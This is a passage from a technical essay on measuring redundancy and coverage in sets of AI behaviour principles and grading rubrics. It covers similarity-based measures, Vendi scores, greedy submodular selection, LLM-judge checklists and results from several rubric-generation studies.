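Some evaluators may skip the judging and report the average similarity between the principles' embeddings. In a large set, duplicates barely change this average. Suppose 100 principles consist of 50 ideas, each stated twice. The redundancy rate is 50%, but only 50 of the 4,950 pairs, or 1%, are duplicates. In a set of ten principles with the same redundancy rate, 5 of the 45 pairs, or 11%, are duplicates.

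The next table compares several measures on four invented sets. Duplicates have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.3.

| Set | Redundancy rate | Average similarity of all pairs | Average similarity to nearest neighbour | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 different principles | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 7.7 |
| 5 principles, each stated twice | 50% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 4.3 |
| 100 different principles | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 45 |
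| 50 principles, each stated twice | 50% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 27 |

A set with repeated items can even have a higher average distance than a more varied set. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares two ways of placing 16 points in a square. The average distance between points is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points are placed at each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread across the square. Someone who chose principles to maximise average distance could likewise end up with a few extreme rules, each repeated several times.

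Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of diversity and advise against average distance, although it is the most widely used. In one test, they built collections of Wikipedia sentences on 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. Other tests varied how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics and how different the topics were. Of these properties, the number of topics is the closest to the number of distinct principles. To measure it, they recommend either the distance to the nearest neighbour or the length of the shortest network connecting all the texts. Every collection contained 10,000 sentences, so the tests don't show how well the measures compare sets of different sizes. The ranking of measures also depended partly on the embedding model.

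### Nearest neighbours

A program finds each principle's nearest neighbour, which is the other principle most similar to it. In the table, this shows duplicates that are not visible in the average. The evaluator can also calculate the share of principles whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeds a threshold, but this share is not the redundancy rate. If 50 ideas each appear twice, all 100 principles have a duplicate, and the redundancy rate is 50%. If one idea appears 50 times and 50 others appear once, only half the principles have a duplicate, but the redundancy rate is almost the same, at 49%.

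The average distance to the nearest neighbour has a similar flaw. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 15 of 16 points on one corner and the last one elsewhere, and compare this with eight separate pairs of identical points. The first arrangement scores higher, even though it has only two distinct positions and the second has eight, because any point with a duplicate has a nearest-neighbour distance of zero. The connecting network avoids this problem because a duplicate adds no length to it, while the distances between distinct points still count.

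Nearest neighbours also get closer as a set grows. Suppose each pair of unrelated principles has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the similarity threshold by accident. A principle in a set of ten has nine possible neighbours, so the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is about 9%. In a set of 100, it is about 63%. An evaluator who uses the same threshold for both sets would find many more apparent duplicates in the larger one, so people should read a sample of the flagged pairs at each size.

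### Effective numbers

A different approach is to estimate how many distinct principles a set is worth. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a method that ecologists use to count species. A program puts the similarities between all *n* principles into a square table, divides every entry by *n*, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The Vendi score is

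$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) explains that if a set consists of groups of identical items, and items from different groups have a similarity of zero, each group has one eigenvalue, equal to its share of the set. A set of 50 ideas that each appear twice would then have 50 eigenvalues of 1/50 and a Vendi score of 50.

In the worked example, accuracy and brevity would each have an eigenvalue of 2/8, and the other four ideas would each have 1/8. The score is 5.7, slightly below the number of distinct meanings, six, because it falls when some ideas appear more often than others. Dividing the score by eight and subtracting the result from one gives 29%, compared with a redundancy rate of 25%.

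Real embeddings make the Vendi score harder to interpret, because even unrelated principles have some similarity. In the table, 100 different principles score only 45, although none are duplicates. Dividing by size does not make sets of different sizes comparable, because the score is 77% of the set's size for ten different principles and 45% for 100. For sets of the same size, the Vendi score detects duplicates much better than average similarity does. When half of the 100 principles are duplicates, the score drops from 45 to 27, while average similarity rises only from 0.30 to 0.31.

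*Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that scores based on fewer than 10,000 items did not settle at a stable value when similarity was calculated with the Gaussian kernel, a common method. They did settle with similarity measures that use a limited number of dimensions. Cosine similarity between embeddings is one such measure, but principle sets are so small that their scores will still depend on size.

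*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs, shows how to report the uncertainty. Its 73 sites scored 12.0 on a version of the Vendi score that gives common designs more influence. Recalculating the score on random subsets of 66 sites gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8, and another method gave a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 15.0. The study avoids the usual bootstrap, which draws items at random and allows repeats, because the repeats count as duplicates and lower the score. They would lower a principle set's score too. Sorting the sites into types gave effective numbers of 6.0 and 8.0, depending on the formula, so a published effective number means little without the method used to calculate it.

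Every measure in common use gives odd results in some cases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example in which moving one of three items further from the other two lowers the Vendi score from 1.941 to 1.916. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proposes a measure that rises with each new distinct item and stays the same when an item is duplicated. This would suit principle sets, but like coverage, it could never fall as a set grew.

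### AutoLibra's search for a size

Zhu and colleagues chose the size of their agent metric sets by experiment. They generated 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each and, among those with coverage within one percentage point of the best, picked the least redundant. They then searched again among sets within two metrics of that size. The scores usually settled within three rounds, and more elaborate searches, including genetic algorithms, did no better. A developer could use the same procedure for principles.

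Coverage levelled off at about 6 to 10 metrics, depending on the dataset, while redundancy kept rising. Part of that rise is automatic, because redundancy here is the share of an agent's ratings that match no point in the human feedback. Suppose a person makes two points about a run, and half the metrics apply to it. Six metrics would give the run three ratings, at least one of them unmatched, while 12 would give it six ratings, at least four of them unmatched, even if no two metrics overlap. The rise in redundancy is therefore weak evidence that metrics overlap more in larger sets.

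The one-point tolerance is also very narrow. The metrics were generated from 80 runs with one or two points of feedback each, so a set would be ruled out if it missed about two more points of feedback than the best set, no matter how much less redundant it was. A developer with so little feedback could reasonably allow a wider margin.

Coverage can level off while the set still lacks metrics for rare concerns. If a concern accounts for 1% of the feedback, a metric for it can raise coverage by only one point, which looks like part of the flat stretch of the curve. Sotopia, a simulation of social situations, has existing expert-written dimensions that include relationships and social rules, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these capture rare behaviours that their own metrics miss.

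### When more principles make predictions worse

Coverage cannot fall as a set grows, but the accuracy of its predictions can. Clifford and colleagues used a majority vote among principles to predict which of two answers people preferred, and plotted accuracy against the number of principles. With the refined principles from ICAI+, accuracy improved little after 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena, it fell beyond that point because the weaker principles could outvote the better ones. They chose 30 principles for their main experiments.

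Adding principles that are only slightly better than guessing can make a set's majority vote less accurate. Suppose three principles are each right 70% of the time, independently, and apply to every pair. Their majority vote is right 78% of the time. Adding two principles that are each right 52% of the time lowers this to 73%.

The curve depends on how Clifford and colleagues built the sets. They added principles one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs, so later principles were bound to help less. They didn't plot a curve for an LLM judge that reads the whole list, because each size would have required new model calls. Their figure of 30 is a sensible size for a majority vote on these datasets, but it is little evidence of how many principles people need to express their concerns.

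*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found a different pattern with criteria for judging images and other media. Accuracy rose from 69.8% with one criterion to 70.2% with five and 74.4% with 20. The judge applied the whole rubric in a single call for each comparison, so a weak criterion did not automatically count as much as a strong one. This may explain why accuracy kept rising, but the tasks also differ. The paper warns that longer lists are more likely to contain noisy or redundant criteria.

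### Long checklists and LLM judges

Asgari and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence on length. They lengthened the checklist while keeping the judge and the answers fixed. They used 160 model-written answers and news summaries from RAGTruth, half of which human annotators had judged faithful to their sources, and 146 conversation summaries from SummEdits, half of which were consistent with the conversation. The table shows percentages.

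| Checks | RAGTruth: faithful texts passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful texts caught | SummEdits: consistent summaries passed | SummEdits: inconsistent summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one overall verdict) | 80.6 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 86.3 | 77.4 |
| 6 | 55.6 | 96.2 | 79.5 | 80.8 |
| 10 | 41.2 | 95.0 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

On RAGTruth, going from three checks to ten lowered the share of faithful texts that passed by 36 points and raised the share of unfaithful texts caught by less than three. Much of the loss came from particular checks. A check against conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports failed about half of the faithful answers to questions, which often had to combine several passages.

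Adding checks did no harm when the checks were good. On the security reports, going from two to six handwritten checks raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 96%. Scores also depend on the rule for combining verdicts. One set of model-written checklists passed only 5.6% of correct reports when every check had to succeed, but 69.4% when one failure was allowed. A developer who requires answers to satisfy every principle in a constitution should expect the same problem, but using the principles to compare two answers avoids it.

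Researchers disagree less about how to present a long list. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were more accurate when they checked one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list at once. However, its benchmark favours separate judging, because it kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed after reading the whole list, and many of its reference answers came from models that had then judged the criteria separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate judgements for its main results, to avoid halo effects, in which an overall impression influences the verdict on each criterion.

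Judging each pair of principle and concern separately keeps one principle from influencing the verdict on another, but it also gives false matches more chances to accumulate. An evaluator can then have a person check the matches, starting with concerns that only one principle matches, since a single error there would change the coverage.

### Comparing sets fairly

The simplest precaution is to compare sets of equal size. If one set has *n* principles and the other has only *m*, the evaluator can draw *m* principles at random from the larger set, many times, and average the coverage. For concern coverage there is also an exact formula. If *k* of the *n* principles match a concern, the chance that a random selection of *m* covers it is

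$$1-\binom{n-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}$$

Suppose a rival set has four principles that cover four of the ten concerns in the worked example. Its raw coverage is 40%, compared with 50% for the eight principles. If four of the eight are selected at random, accuracy and brevity each have a 79% chance of being covered, and politeness, privacy and uncertainty each have a 50% chance. These selections cover 31% of the concerns on average, so the rival set has higher coverage at equal size. The average redundancy rate of the selections is 11%, compared with 25% for all eight principles.

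Random selection puts a set at a disadvantage if its principles were written to complement each other. The best four of the eight would cover 40%, the same as the rival set. Evaluators should state which comparison they made and use the same selection method for both sets.

The number of principles is also an imperfect measure of a set's size, because one long principle can contain several rules. When Aich and colleagues deliberately merged criteria in grading rubrics, the rubrics lost 3.9 criteria on average. Evaluators should therefore split compound principles before counting them, and also publish the total word count.

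Their experiments also show how easily size can be mistaken for quality. Planting paraphrases added 7.3 criteria per rubric on average. This changed the number of criteria by 2.30 standard deviations and the redundancy score by 0.64, so counting the criteria would have detected the paraphrases better. A stricter test would keep the size constant by replacing some criteria with paraphrases of others.

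Where possible, the evaluator should plot coverage and redundancy at every size instead of choosing one size in advance, because one method may be better at 10 principles and another at 40. Each point should be an average over several generated sets, not the score of the best one. The evaluator should fix the order in which principles are added before the test and measure coverage on held-out items. A list of the concerns still unmatched at each size will show whether any serious ones remain where the coverage curve is flat.

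One useful baseline is a random set of the same size drawn from the developer's own candidate pool, which shows whether the selection method adds anything. In a similar comparison, Clifford and colleagues drew equal numbers of refined and unrefined principles at random and found that the refined ones predicted preferences better in a ten-principle majority vote. The training experiment in *C3AI* had no random baseline of the same size.

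The other baseline is a set of principles written for an unrelated purpose, which shows how much coverage a set can get from vague wording and judging errors. With 50 principles and a 2% error rate, an unrelated set that covered none of the concerns would appear to cover 64% of them. If the developer's own 50 principles score 85%, the 21-point difference is more informative than the 85% score.

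## Choosing a smaller set without losing coverage

A developer who generates several hundred candidate principles has to cut them down to a set that people can read. Scoring each candidate separately and keeping the best selects redundant principles, because two principles on the same popular concern both score well. In the worked example, P1 and P2 each match 30 mentions, P3 matches 20, and P4 and P5 match 15 each. The five highest scorers are P1 to P5, which cover accuracy, politeness and brevity, or 65% of mentions. This set omits privacy and uncertainty, although the pool contains a principle on each.

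### Adding whatever covers most of the remainder

The greedy method scores each candidate by its marginal coverage, which is the coverage it would add to that of the principles already chosen. The method recalculates the scores after each choice.

| Step | Principle added | Mentions it adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 (accuracy) | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | P3 (politeness) | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | P4 (brevity) | 15 | 65 |
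| 4 | P6 (privacy) | 10 | 75 |
| 5 | P7 (admitting uncertainty) | 8 | 83 |

Once P1 is in the set, P2 adds no coverage and drops to the bottom. Five principles cover 83% of mentions, as much as all eight did, and the redundancy rate falls from 25% to zero. P1 and P2 tie at the first step, so the developer can choose whichever has the clearer wording.

The method works because coverage has diminishing returns. A principle can never add more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If $f(S)$ is the coverage of a set $S$, and $A$ is part of a larger set $B$, then for any principle $x$ outside $B$

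$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\ \ge\ f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B)$$

Coverage also never falls when the set grows. As Karkehabadi and colleagues note, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that under these two conditions the greedy method reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of principles.

The proof is short. Let $k$ be the number of principles allowed, $f^*$ the best coverage that any $k$ of them can reach, and $f_i$ the greedy set's coverage after $i$ steps. Adding all $k$ of the best principles to the greedy set would raise its coverage to at least $f^*$, so at least one of them must add $(f^*-f_i)/k$ or more. The greedy method picks a principle that adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ steps

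$$f^*-f_k\ \le\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k f^*\ \le\ \frac{f^*}{e}$$

With five principles, the guarantee is slightly better, at 67%.

If every principle matches at most one concern, as in the worked example, the greedy result is the best possible. With compound principles, it may not be. Suppose the set may have only two principles, and the candidates are "be accurate and polite" (50 mentions), "be accurate and protect privacy" (40) and "be polite and brief" (35). The greedy method picks the first and then the third, which adds only the 15 mentions of brevity because politeness is already covered, for a total of 65. The second and third together would cover 75. Splitting compound principles before the selection avoids this problem.

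The guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts, and if that is mentions, the greedy method adds principles for rare concerns last. If the pool also contained a principle on child safety, which is mentioned twice, the greedy method would add it sixth, so a limit of five principles would exclude it. A developer who considers some concerns essential can include principles for those first and use the greedy method to fill the remaining places.

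Matching errors are another risk. At the 2% error rate used earlier, a pool of 400 candidates will almost certainly contain a false match for every uncovered concern. The greedy method tends to select these candidates because they appear to add coverage that no others do. Someone should therefore read the matches that justified each choice, which is manageable for a set of 30 principles.

### How much a poor selection can lose

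Karkehabadi and colleagues measured how much coverage is lost between the pool and the final selection. They studied rubrics for legal due diligence, so the results apply to principles for AI behaviour only by analogy. They took 20 tasks from Harvey LAB, a collection of more than 1,200 realistic legal assignments. They developed their method on 16 of the tasks and tested it on the other four. In one test task, the system had to review eight documents about a software vendor and write a memo for a procurement committee. The experts' rubric for that memo has 73 criteria, one of which requires the summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million.

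The researchers generated between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per test task, without showing the model the expert rubric. These pools covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average, according to an LLM judge. They then compared two ways of shortening the pools. The first ranked the candidates without the expert rubric, as a real user would have to. The second, the greedy method, used the rubric to check how much coverage each candidate would add. The table shows the percentage of expert criteria covered.

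| Criteria kept | Ranked without the expert rubric | Greedy, with the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 44.5 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 66.2 |
| 30 | 24.3 | 81.6 |
| 60 | 34.9 | 87.6 |
| 100 | 53.1 | 87.6 |
| 200 | 72.2 | 87.6 |

Sixty well-chosen criteria covered 87.6%, as much as the full pool, while the 60 chosen by the ranking covered 34.9%. Karkehabadi and colleagues call this 52.7-point difference the coverage-selection gap. It appeared on all four tasks, where the ranking's 60 criteria covered between 31.5% and 37.3%.

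The gap overstates what a better ranking could recover, since any ranking must be made without knowing which criteria the experts will want. A comparison with random selection would help. Karkehabadi and colleagues do not report one, but it can be estimated roughly. If each covered expert criterion had two matching candidates in a pool of 390, the average size, 60 random candidates would cover 25% of the expert criteria. With three matches each, the 60 candidates would cover 35%, the same as the ranking. Either number of matches is plausible, because on one development task between 22% and 40% of the candidates from each kind of search were relevant to the expert rubric.

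The ranking also compares badly with a much simpler method. When asked once for a complete rubric, the same model covered about 80% of the expert criteria, averaged over the four tasks. Karkehabadi and colleagues don't report how long those rubrics were, but the rubrics did better than the ranked selection from the large pool unless they had more than 200 criteria.

A developer of a principle set is in a better position than the legal system was, because the comments are available. The developer can list the concerns in them and run the greedy method against that list. The selected set will fit the comments used to choose it, so the developer should measure coverage on held-out comments.

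### Why ranking by recurrence favours duplicates

The ranking in the legal study scores each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool:

$$s(c)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c'\in N_5(c)}\cos\big(\phi(c),\phi(c')\big)$$

Here $\phi(c)$ is the embedding of candidate $c$, and $N_5(c)$ is the set of its five nearest neighbours. The idea is that a requirement the model generates repeatedly is probably relevant.

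Suppose the pool for a principle set contains six wordings of "give correct information", each with a similarity of 0.9 to the others. Each wording's nearest neighbours are the other five, so it scores 0.9. The only principle on child safety has a similarity of 0.4 to its nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.4 and ranks below all six. Choosing one wording doesn't lower the scores of the others, so ten ideas with six wordings each could fill a set of 60.

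Recurrence partly predicts relevance. Karkehabadi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.664, meaning a relevant candidate outranks an irrelevant one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discarding the lowest-scoring 30% of candidates raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 0.066. But precision does not account for duplicates, so F1 can improve while the set stays repetitive.

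Pruning by a language model did worse. In one version the model judged the criteria individually, and in another it picked a representative from each group of similar criteria. Both versions lowered F1 by 0.098 because they removed useful criteria that rarely came up. A developer who has a model prune a list of principles should check which concerns have lost their only matching principle.

Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest choosing candidates jointly, for example with a facility-location objective. In its standard form, this objective adds up how well the selected set $S$ represents every candidate in the pool $P$:

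$$F(S)=\sum_{c\in P}\ \max_{s\in S}\ \text{sim}(c,s)$$

Once the set includes one wording about correct information, adding a second contributes almost nothing, because the first already represents the whole group. This objective also has diminishing returns, so the greedy guarantee holds as long as no similarity is negative. It doesn't require a list of concerns, but a group of six candidates still counts six times as much as a single candidate. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test this objective.

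### New kinds of search and more of the same

Selection can't recover criteria that are missing from the pool, so Karkehabadi and colleagues searched the documents in several ways to fill it. In one search, they proposed criteria freely in four separate runs. In others, they went through the contracts clause by clause, followed each company or person across documents, or checked whether the analysis should mention stated facts. They also added missing amounts, dates and clause numbers to existing criteria.

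Tracking names across documents can reveal problems that no single document shows. In the researchers' example, a text mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, but a table lists six worth $1.775 million. A useful criterion would require the reviewer to flag the difference.

Adding a search by contract clause raised recall by 10 percentage points, adding one by name raised it by 9, and adding one by stated fact raised it by 6. Generating more criteria with the existing searches raised recall by at most 1.5 points and lowered F1 by up to 0.07. On the two tasks where the researchers could combine their pool with the rubric from the single request, the two together covered 93.4% of the expert criteria, compared with 89.5% for the pool alone and 82.9% for the rubric alone.

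The equivalent for a principle set would be to go through the same comments by subject, by type of user and by type of complaint, instead of running one prompt many times. Nobody has tested whether the gains would be similar.

The legal results have serious limits. The test covers only four tasks from one professional field, and no person checked the matches made by the LLM judge described earlier. Judging errors would especially affect the greedy column, since the method would select any criterion that the judge wrongly matched. The raw judgements were no longer available for recalculation. The published two-to-four-point margins of error describe variation between criteria within these tasks, not how results would vary on new tasks.

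### When repetition costs little accuracy

Clifford and colleagues compared individual and joint selection on principles generated from human preferences. Individual selection ranks principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes, as Inverse Constitutional AI does. Joint selection uses the greedy rule from their main experiments, which selects principles to make their majority vote as accurate as possible on the training pairs. This differs from the greedy method described above, which selects for coverage.

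Individual selection produced near-duplicates. Of the first ten refined principles selected this way on AlpacaEval, five call for specific details or concrete examples and differ mainly in their exceptions. One makes an exception for hypothetical requests, and another for requests for brevity. If those five share one meaning and the rest are distinct, four of the ten are redundant, a rate of 40%. The greedy list is more varied, with principles on numerical limits, formatting and metaphors, although two of its principles call for correct and complete information.

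The repetition did not make the predictions noticeably worse. The table shows the percentage of held-out preferences that each selection predicted correctly, averaged over the datasets and models.

| Method of combining | Original principles, greedy | Original principles, individual | ICAI+ principles, greedy | ICAI+ principles, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge reads the whole list | 64.5 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 66.4 |
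| Majority vote | 61.5 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.7 | 61.4 | 63.3 | 63.5 |

With the original principles and a majority vote, individual selection reached 62.7% on new pairs and the greedy rule 61.5%. The margins of error are about two points, so the two are practically equal. (The paper's main results give 60.7% for the same greedy rule, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The greedy rule had led by 70.5% to 66.8% on the training pairs because it picked combinations that happened to work on them, and that lead disappeared on new pairs.

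Redundancy can still do harm, because duplicates take places from other principles. They may push out the only principle on privacy, for example, and the earlier calculation for P6 showed that prediction accuracy would hardly drop as a result. Clifford and colleagues did not measure coverage of people's concerns, so their comparison shows only that repetition does little harm when the goal is to predict choices.

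Their paper also describes a greedy rule that produces near-duplicates. It chooses principles to maximise accuracy, with each pair decided by the most accurate principle that applies. A slightly different wording can raise accuracy by applying to a few pairs that the first wording missed, so the program keeps adding variants. Greedy selection removes repetition only if the objective does not reward it.

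### Auto-Rubric and the coding rate

A different approach is to reward variety directly. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method known as Auto-Rubric, which derives criteria for judging answers from preference data. A language model writes criteria for one pair of answers and checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred answer. If the judge picks the other one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The criteria from all pairs go into a pool, and a greedy program selects from it the set with the highest coding rate:

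$$C(R)=\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E_R^{\top}E_R\right)$$

$R$ is the selected set and $|R|$ is its size. The columns of $E_R$ are the embeddings of the criteria in $R$. If the embeddings have length one, $E_R^{\top}E_R$ is the matrix of their cosine similarities. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, sets how small a difference between embeddings counts. The determinant is large when the embeddings point in many different directions and small when they nearly coincide.

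With natural logarithms, one criterion has a coding rate of 0.80, and two unrelated criteria have a rate of 1.10. Adding a third unrelated criterion would raise the rate to 1.27, whereas adding a copy of one of the first two would lower it to 1.07. The rate can fall because the formula divides by the size of the set. The program can use a fall as a signal to stop, but the 63% guarantee no longer applies because it requires a measure that never falls as criteria are added.

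Xie and colleagues process ten preference pairs at a time and stop when two batches in a row each raise the rate by less than 0.002. With pairs from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, this happened after 70 pairs, when the set had about 60 criteria. They conclude that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. However, the formula makes late additions look unimportant. If the set had 60 unrelated criteria, adding another unrelated one would raise the rate by only 0.001. A batch that added a single new concern, even one as important as child safety, would therefore fall below the 0.002 threshold.

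The coding rate also does not depend on how many people raised a concern. In the worked example, suppose P1 and P2 have identical embeddings, as do P4 and P5, and all other similarities are zero. Any five of the six distinct meanings then have the same coding rate, even though mention-weighted coverage is 83% without the list-formatting rule, P8, and 53% without accuracy. Recurrence ranking has the opposite weakness, because it favours the most typical candidates. A developer could use the coding rate to break ties between sets with equal coverage.

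With Qwen3-32B as the judge, criteria selected using the coding rate led to 82.3% correct answers on RewardBench2, a test of preference judgements, compared with 79.1% for randomly selected criteria and 75.6% without any. Random selection therefore achieved more than half of the gain. On another test, RM-Bench, the judge scored 88.1% with the coding-rate selection and 86.8% with random selection. Xie and colleagues did not compare the method with k-means or with simply removing duplicates.

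Auto-Rubric also tested principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with six judges. Averaged over four benchmarks, its own method scored 0.15 to 3.1 points higher with five judges and one point lower with the sixth. These comparisons cover each method as a whole, so they provide little evidence about the selection step alone.

In its final step, Auto-Rubric groups the selected criteria under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, comprehensive coverage and fidelity to the context. Removing any one heading lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.1 points, which Xie and colleagues take as evidence that the headings complement each other. Some repetition remains, since compliance includes answering every sub-question and comprehensive coverage includes addressing all parts of the prompt.

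None of the five headings is about harm, privacy or fairness, yet accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench2 rose from 77.1% to 87.5%. Here too, better predictions on a subject do not show that the set has a principle about it.

### Searching for what is still missing

A selection method can report which known concerns have no principle, but it cannot discover new ones. *Rubricon* describes a pipeline that alternates between adding and removing criteria, again for grading rubrics. A language model drafts five rubrics for a task, and the program keeps the one that best separates the answers of a strong model from those of a weak one. It then looks for omissions in four ways:

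1. **Gap fill** takes criteria from the four rejected drafts if the chosen rubric lacks them.
2. **Prompt coverage** splits the task into single requirements and adds criteria for any that the rubric covers partly or not at all.
3. **Negative probing** has a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric may fail to penalise. A separate reviewer, who sees only the task and the answer, lists the defects, and the model turns the relevant ones into criteria.
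4. **Completeness probing** has a model write an answer that satisfies every criterion. A reviewer who has not seen the rubric then lists what a good answer would still need.

The researchers used rank correlation to measure how closely the generated rubric's ranking of eight models' answers matched an expert rubric's ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. This doesn't measure what share of the expert criteria the generated rubric covers. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

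| Rubric after this stage | Number of criteria | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Examining answers for faults helped on average, while taking more criteria from the spare drafts did not. This fits the legal study, where new kinds of search found more than extra volume did. The shorter rubric also did better than the longer version before pruning. A second round of additions and pruning raised the correlation to 0.428.

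The pruning step removes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy and those that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, but it does not look for duplicates. The second test would be risky for principles about AI behaviour. If the stronger model writes longer answers, for example, the test might remove a principle on brevity that many people asked for.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) uses answers in a similar way to train a rubric generator. The generator writes eight rubrics for the same question, and another model writes an answer to fit each one. A rubric earns a higher reward if its answer also scores well under the other rubrics, since an answer written to fit a narrow rubric tends to neglect everything else. The training also penalises criteria in the same rubric that give identical verdicts on all eight answers. Eight answers are few for this purpose,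 because two unrelated criteria that each pass 90% of answers would agree on all eight about 20% of the time. The eight rubrics may also all omit the same thing, since they come from one generator.

Completeness probing would be easy to adapt to a principle set. In the worked example, a model could answer a request for dangerous instructions and still satisfy all eight principles, as long as the answer was accurate, polite, brief and respectful of privacy, admitted uncertainty, and used a list. A reviewer who saw only the request and the answer should object to the danger, which would give the developer a candidate for one of the missing concerns. The developer should then look for that concern in the comments. If nobody raised it, the comments don't support the new principle, and the developer should mark it as an addition.
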